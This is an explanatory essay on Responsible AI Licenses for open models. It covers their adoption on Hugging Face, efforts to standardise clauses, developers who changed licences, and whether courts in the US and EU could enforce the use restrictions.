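Most figures on adoption come from Hugging Face, a website where developers can publish models and label each one with a license. McDuff and colleagues' 2024 study found 174,163 models with a license in January of that year. Of these, 41,700 (24.0 percent) carried a RAIL, up from 209 (1 percent) in September 2022. Only Apache 2.0 was more common, at 38.1 percent. Another 3,566 models used Meta's Llama 2 license, which also contains behavioral-use clauses. RAILs ranked fourth by downloads, however, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licenses.

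The rise owes much to the image generator Stable Diffusion. McDuff and colleagues attribute to it the fact that text-to-image models were the most common type under these licenses. Because of the flow-down duty, thousands of labels may result from CompVis's choice of license for that one model. Critical Science Reading Group's *Responsible AI licenses (RAIL)* (2025) later reported that 28,613 of the 77,022 models with an OpenRAIL label on June 12, 2025 carried the license written for Stable Diffusion. Almost all the rest had either a generic label that doesn't specify which OpenRAIL applies or the license of a later image model.

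McDuff and colleagues (2025) examined 1,704,180 models on the site, of which almost 650,000 had a license. RAILs accounted for 12.1 percent of these and open-source licenses for 61.5 percent. RAILs covered less than 5 percent of all the models, including the majority that had no license. Missing licenses are a wider problem. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) also found that over a third of the items it examined declared no license.

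It isn't clear what the 12.1 percent includes. The paper defines RAIL as any license with behavioral-use clauses, and names Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma among its examples. But 12.1 percent of 650,000 is about 78,000 models, and the reading group found nearly that many under OpenRAIL labels alone at around the same time. If both counts are right, they leave little room for the many models derived from Llama and Gemma, so the published percentage may exclude those models despite the paper's definition.

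The number of models under these licenses nearly doubled between the two studies, a trend McDuff and colleagues call "increasing adoption", but the share of licensed models that use them fell by half. If the later figure includes Llama and Gemma, the OpenRAIL family's share fell even further.

In August 2026, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* reported that 61.4 percent of the top 500 models had permissive licenses, including 223 models under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT. Another 17.8 percent had custom licenses that include a use policy, such as RAILs, the Llama license and an agreement from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A further 3.4 percent were Gemma models, which came with a separate use policy. Roughly a fifth of the leading models therefore restrict use in some form, but many do so under a company's own terms rather than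 an OpenRAIL.

Alibaba's Qwen models alone made up 19.2 percent of that list, nearly all under Apache 2.0. Alibaba also has a usage policy for them, but the model cards don't mention it. A few popular model families like Qwen can change the totals substantially, as Stable Diffusion did earlier in OpenRAIL's favor. That makes it risky to judge OpenRAIL by these figures. Some companies may well avoid it because it isn't open source, but the figures would look the same if developers simply picked the strongest model available and accepted its license.

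### Standard clauses

The 2024 study argued that too many versions of these licenses would confuse users. It compared 77 clauses from seven licenses and sorted them into 22 kinds of restriction. Nearly all the licenses addressed discrimination, disinformation and illegal use, but only some covered medical advice. Even clauses on the same subject differ in wording, and a company that uses models under different licenses needs to know whether the differences matter. For example, BigScience forbids people to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others", while Llama's policy also forbids promoting or facilitating harassment.

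McDuff and colleagues proposed "standardized customization", in which developers choose from a fixed list of clauses. They had interviewed four researchers who had released projects under such licenses, and a single license for everyone would not have suited two of them. One said that licensing was outside the team's expertise and would have required resources the team didn't have. The other, a roboticist, needed a term about physical damage that existing licenses lacked.

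The RAIL Initiative's license generator, which went online in March 2024, puts the proposal into practice. It has ten mandatory clauses and fifteen optional ones. By May 2025 people had used it to make 308 licenses, not counting obvious tests. About half of the users customized the clauses, and the most common type of license allowed only research. More than half of the licenses covered models, and nearly half covered source code. The games company Roblox used one for a model that generates 3D objects. But making a license takes a few minutes, and the total doesn't measure how many were applied to work that anyone else uses.

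This partly answers Stallman's worry about spinach. If developers draw on the same 25 clauses, a lawyer can learn them once. The combinations will still vary, and the generator makes it easier to produce new ones. The engineering association IEEE has also published a standard in this area, IEEE 2840, which it developed with the RAIL Initiative. McDuff and colleagues hope the standard will make the licenses more coherent and easier to track.

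### Developers who changed their terms

Several well-known developers have moved between use-restricted and open-source licenses. DeepSeek released its V3 model with behavioral-use clauses and its later R1 model under the MIT license. According to McDuff and colleagues, Stable Diffusion went from a license with use restrictions to an open-source one and back again. The Allen Institute for AI first published Dolma, a collection of text for training language models, under its own ImpACT license, which restricts use. It then switched to ODC-By, a database license that mainly requires attribution. The change allowed the institute to release OLMo, a family of models trained on Dolma, under Apache 2.0.

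The Dolma case is the clearest evidence that use restrictions can constrain developers, because the terms on the data affected what the institute could do with the model. The other changes show only that developers were willing to reconsider their first choice of license. McDuff and colleagues suggest that developers are unsure about clauses that nobody has standardized or tested in court. That is plausible, but DeepSeek might equally have chosen MIT to get R1 into as many products as possible, and Stable Diffusion's return to restrictions doesn't fit a general move away from them.

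Restrictions also disappear without any decision by the original developer. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced how license labels change when people adapt models on Hugging Face, and found a drift away from the Gemma, Llama and OpenRAIL terms. Those who replaced Gemma's license most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which restricts use. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) audited 1.6 million models and 140,000 GitHub projects to see how licenses change when models are built into applications. In 35.5 percent of the steps from a model to an application, the application's developers dropped restrictive clauses and used a permissive license. Some may have had permission or kept the restrictions in a separate document, but the next user cannot tell from an ordinary MIT license that any restrictions exist.

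## Can anyone enforce the use restrictions?

Developers who drop a RAIL's restrictions break the license, and so do users who ignore them, but this matters little unless somebody can enforce the license. Open-source licensors have won in court on terms about copying and distribution, whereas a RAIL's main restrictions concern what people do with a model once they have it.

### Conditions and promises

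The leading US case is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), which concerned free software for controlling model trains. Robert Jacobsen's project let anyone copy its files if they kept the authors' names and copyright notices. Matthew Katzer's company put the files into a commercial product without the names or notices. A federal appeals court ruled that these terms were conditions of the permission to copy, so copying the files without meeting them could infringe Jacobsen's copyright.

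A license may also contain promises, which lawyers call covenants. A licensee who breaks a promise still has permission to copy, so the licensor can sue only for breach of contract. The licensor normally has to prove a financial loss to win damages, and a lab that gave its model away may not have suffered one.

*MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) makes it hard to treat a ban on a use as a condition. Blizzard forbade players of its online game World of Warcraft to use bots, and MDY sold a bot that played the game for them. Blizzard argued that players who ran the bot infringed its copyright. The appeals court for the western states held that the ban was only a promise, because cheating with a bot doesn't violate any of the owner's rights under copyright. The judges reasoned that otherwise a software company could turn any conduct it disliked into infringement. An infringement suit needs a term that directly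 limits the copyright permission, as Henderson and Lemley (2025) explain in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*.

By that reasoning, people who use a language model to harass others break a promise rather than infringe copyright, because harassment involves no more copying of the weights than permitted use does. BigCode made compliance with its restrictions "a condition to the grants", but a court following *MDY* would still ask how the harassment relates to copying. A firm that distributes a fine-tuned model without the restrictions is closer to Katzer's position. The open-source precedent therefore supports the duty to pass on the restrictions more strongly than the restrictions themselves.

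### Copyright in model weights

Jacobsen and Blizzard both owned copyright in software that people had written. Henderson and Lemley, a computer scientist and a law professor, doubt that anyone owns copyright in model weights. Their first reason is that US copyright requires a human author. The Copyright Office compares people who prompt an image generator to clients instructing an artist, because the machine determines how their instructions are carried out. Henderson and Lemley think much the same is true of training, since engineers choose the data and the method but not the billions of numbers that result.

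A federal appeals court confirmed the human-author rule in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), but the applicant there had named a machine as the only author of a picture. A lab would name its engineers, and a court would have to decide whether their choices were creative enough.

The second reason is that copyright doesn't cover procedures or methods of operation. Weights are numerical instructions for turning an input into an output, so a court may consider them purely functional.

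Compiled software is a counterexample, because courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though hardly anyone can read it. People who download a model also copy all of it, whereas many of the cases on functional software involved only parts of a program. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code translates source code that a programmer wrote, while weights don't translate anything a person wrote. That difference explains why courts could protect object code and not weights, but Henderson and Lemley are still predicting what courts will do.

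A lab would also have trouble claiming copyright in the weights as a compilation of its training data, because labs seldom own that data, the United States has no separate right in databases, and collecting whatever is on the internet isn't creative enough to qualify for copyright. The lab would also help the authors who are suing AI companies if it argued, as they do, that its model contains copies of its training texts.

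Copyright is more likely to protect the software that runs a model than the model's other parts, so a RAIL for source code has a firmer legal basis than one for weights. But users can usually replace that software with another program, and BigScience and BigCode did not apply the use restrictions to their code.

European law may not do much to establish ownership of model weights. Henderson and Lemley cite a 2021 article in which Begoña Gonzalez Otero made a similar argument about EU copyright. The EU grants a database right to those who invest substantially in a collection, but the right covers collections of independent items that people can look up one by one, and a single weight means nothing without the others.

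If copyright doesn't cover a model's weights, the licensor can't threaten to sue for infringement, which is the main way licensors enforce the GPL. People who find the weights on another website don't need permission and can ignore the license.

### Contracts without copyright

The licensor can still rely on a contract if the user agreed to one. US courts generally enforce terms that people click to accept, but not terms that just appear on a website. Meta and Stability AI, which develops Stable Diffusion, require users to click to accept the terms on their official download pages, but Henderson and Lemley found a page that offered Stable Diffusion without any terms.

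Even a valid contract may be unenforceable because federal copyright law preempts it. Congress left facts and ideas outside copyright so that everyone could use them, and a company could undo that choice if it could forbid copying them by contract. Courts therefore usually ask whether a contract claim involves something beyond the rights that copyright covers, but they disagree about what is enough.

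In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a man bought a database of telephone listings and resold the data online, although its license barred commercial use. The appeals court upheld the ban without deciding that anyone owned the listings. It reasoned that a contract, unlike copyright, binds only the people who make it. Many courts follow this approach, which helps RAIL licensors who can show that a user agreed to the terms.

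The appeals court that covers New York was stricter in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of the site's terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court ruled that Genius was trying to control copying, which copyright law governs.

In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California rejected claims by the social network X against a company that collected and sold X users' public posts. He held that X could not use mass standard terms to create a private copyright system. He distinguished such terms from a contract negotiated between two companies, and wrote that privacy laws should survive preemption. RAILs are mass standard terms too, but a licensor who wants to stop harassment isn't trying to charge for access to public information.

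Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building competing models to be the hardest to enforce. Responsible-use terms are more likely to be enforceable because a ban on impersonation protects privacy and a ban on malicious code protects the public. Specific terms that have little to do with copying have the best chance. By that test, OpenRAIL-M's ban on harassment seems easier to enforce than its flow-down duty, which controls distribution and covers models distilled from the original's output. A licensor without copyright may therefore have more success enforcing the bans than the duty to pass them on. *Jacobsen* and *MDY* suggest the reverse for a licensor who has copyright.

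Preemption is an American doctrine, and the EU's highest court has treated a similar problem differently. In 2015 it ruled on Ryanair's case against PR Aviation, a price-comparison site that took flight data from the airline's website despite terms forbidding this. The court held that EU database law doesn't prevent a company from restricting the use of an unprotected database by contract, although national law may still set limits. A licensor might have a stronger case in Europe against a user who agreed to the license.

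### Who could sue a harasser?

A contract binds only those who agreed to it. Mitchell asks what would happen if BigScience released a model, a firm called OtherCorp improved it, and somebody used OtherCorp's version to harass him online.

OtherCorp could sue the harasser if the harasser had accepted its terms, but it has little reason to, especially if the harasser is a paying customer. BigScience has no contract with the harasser. It could sue OtherCorp for leaving the restrictions out of its terms, but if OtherCorp included them and then ignored the abuse, the case would depend on what the license means by "require". Mitchell has the best reason to sue, but he has no contract with any of them. The Hippocratic License 3.0 expressly lets victims sue, while OpenRAIL-M is unclear about whether they can.

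US law sometimes lets outsiders enforce a contract that others made for their benefit. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that promotes free software, is trying to enforce the GPL this way. In October 2021 it sued Vizio for the source code of Linux and other GPL programs on Vizio's televisions. It sued as the buyer of a television rather than as a copyright holder, and asked for no money. A federal court rejected Vizio's argument that copyright law preempted the claim. Vizio raised the argument again in state court, where the judge denied its motion for summary judgment in December 2023.

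The rulings since then have been mixed. In December 2025, FOSS Force (2025) reported a tentative ruling that Vizio owed the Software Freedom Conservancy the source code. Later that month, the judge granted a motion by Vizio in a dispute over whether GPL version 2 also entitles people to the keys they need to install modified software (DLA Piper, 2026). Corbet (2026) explains this old question in *GPLv2 and installation requirements*. The Conservancy reads the order narrowly and still maintains that buyers are owed the installation scripts.

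The judge then took the January 2026 trial off the calendar, according to *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice* (Kühn, 2026). In May, the law firm Baker Botts wrote that the court considered it unsettled whether buyers can demand the code. The Software Freedom Conservancy also argues that Vizio directly offered source code in a television menu and that a Conservancy employee accepted, but the two sides dispute the facts. The Conservancy lists the case as ongoing, with a trial in late 2026.

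A win for the Conservancy would only partly help Mitchell. He could argue that the ban on harassment exists to protect people like him. But a television buyer receives the GPL software, and the GPL is meant to give recipients the source code, whereas a harassment victim may never have received or used the model. Mitchell would remove the doubt by rewriting the license to bind users clearly, require developers to enforce their terms and report suspected violations to those upstream, and let victims sue.

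### Detection and cost

Before anyone can sue, they have to discover the violation. OpenAI can monitor what people do on its servers, but a lab that publishes weights can't see what people run on their own servers. Yuskeselieva (2026), in *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code*, argues that cloud services keep the legal duties in theory but hide the licenses in practice. Some violators are still easy to find because they have to advertise, such as websites that sell sexual deepfakes.

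Someone also has to pay for the lawsuit, and Mitchell points out that the violator may have nothing to give except a promise to stop. A lawsuit is unaffordable for research teams that can't pay a lawyer to draft a license.

Large companies can enforce the use restrictions. In 2025, however, Henderson and Lemley knew of none that had gone to court over them, despite ample evidence that people were using Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of others without consent. Meta sent takedown notices to people who hosted unofficial copies of its Llama model, but for copying rather than harmful use. It gave up as the copies spread and some recipients objected.

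AI companies also have a reason to avoid a test case. They train models on material from websites whose terms may forbid it, and a ruling that made such terms easier to enforce could help the owners of those websites sue them.

The lawyer Kate Downing had already made a broader criticism in her 2023 essay, *AI Licensing Can't Balance "Open" with "Responsible"*. Henderson and Lemley cite it among earlier doubts about whether responsible-use terms are enforceable. Mitchell similarly observes that developers give up some control by releasing their work, and that no license can return all of it. Even supporters of OpenRAIL concede in The Conversation that such licenses are only as good as the ability to enforce them.

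### Enforcement without a lawsuit

A license may change behavior even if nobody sues. Company lawyers check a model's terms before it goes into a product, and a company may obey a doubtful clause to avoid an expensive case that it would probably win. Henderson and Lemley accept this, and cite research by Tess Wilkinson-Ryan showing that people feel bound by contracts that no court would enforce. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) found terms attached to all 86 tools it examined and notes that terms can deter people even after lawmakers void them.

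But a term can only deter people who know about it. Newman and Sawicki cite a study in which only 0.2 percent of internet users clicked through to a site's terms. Use restrictions are therefore likely to deter companies with legal departments the most, but anonymous harassment doesn't usually come from such companies. According to a commentary in Fortune (2023), a license is also unlikely to stop people who already ignore human rights law.

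That objection is weaker where the conduct is legal. The US Constitution, for instance, prevents the government from banning some hate speech and disinformation. A license could restrict some of what the government can't, but mostly among people who take licenses seriously.

Use restrictions may also deter useful work. Meta's terms for Llama 3.2 forbid users to circumvent safety measures and make no exception for good-faith research. Henderson and Lemley warn that honest researchers may avoid testing these measures while attackers keep trying to get around them.

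Hosted services can enforce their rules more directly, by cutting off access. When a political group used OpenAI's model to imitate the presidential candidate Dean Phillips, OpenAI banned the developer's account without relying on copyright or going to court. A lab that hosts its own OpenRAIL model can also ban users, but only from the hosted copy.

For serious harms, Henderson and Lemley think lawyers might work for free, and courts could award legal fees to the winning side. Developers could also support an organization that sues on their behalf. The Conservancy offers an example to follow, but its case against Vizio has lasted five years, and that case concerns software that is clearly under copyright.

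### Public enforcement

In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the owners of websites that used modified open models to make sexual deepfakes. The city sought civil penalties and an order to stop under California's unfair-competition law, which didn't require it to show that anyone owned the weights or that the defendants had accepted a license. Henderson and Lemley prefer public rules of this kind because legislators answer to voters, while AI companies write their terms alone.

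California's AI Transparency Act uses license contracts to help enforce a legal requirement. Certain AI providers must put hidden marks in generated content so that people can identify it as AI-generated. If they license their system, the contract must require licensees to preserve its ability to add the marks. If a provider learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system.

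Henderson and Lemley doubt that this will achieve much for open-weight models if the licenses themselves are unenforceable. But the act imposes the duty to stop directly on the licensee, so that duty may not depend on copyright. It is less clear what happens to people who download the model from someone else and never accept a license. BigScience's OpenRAIL-M makes its copyright grant irrevocable, so a provider covered by the act would probably have to change that term before using the license.
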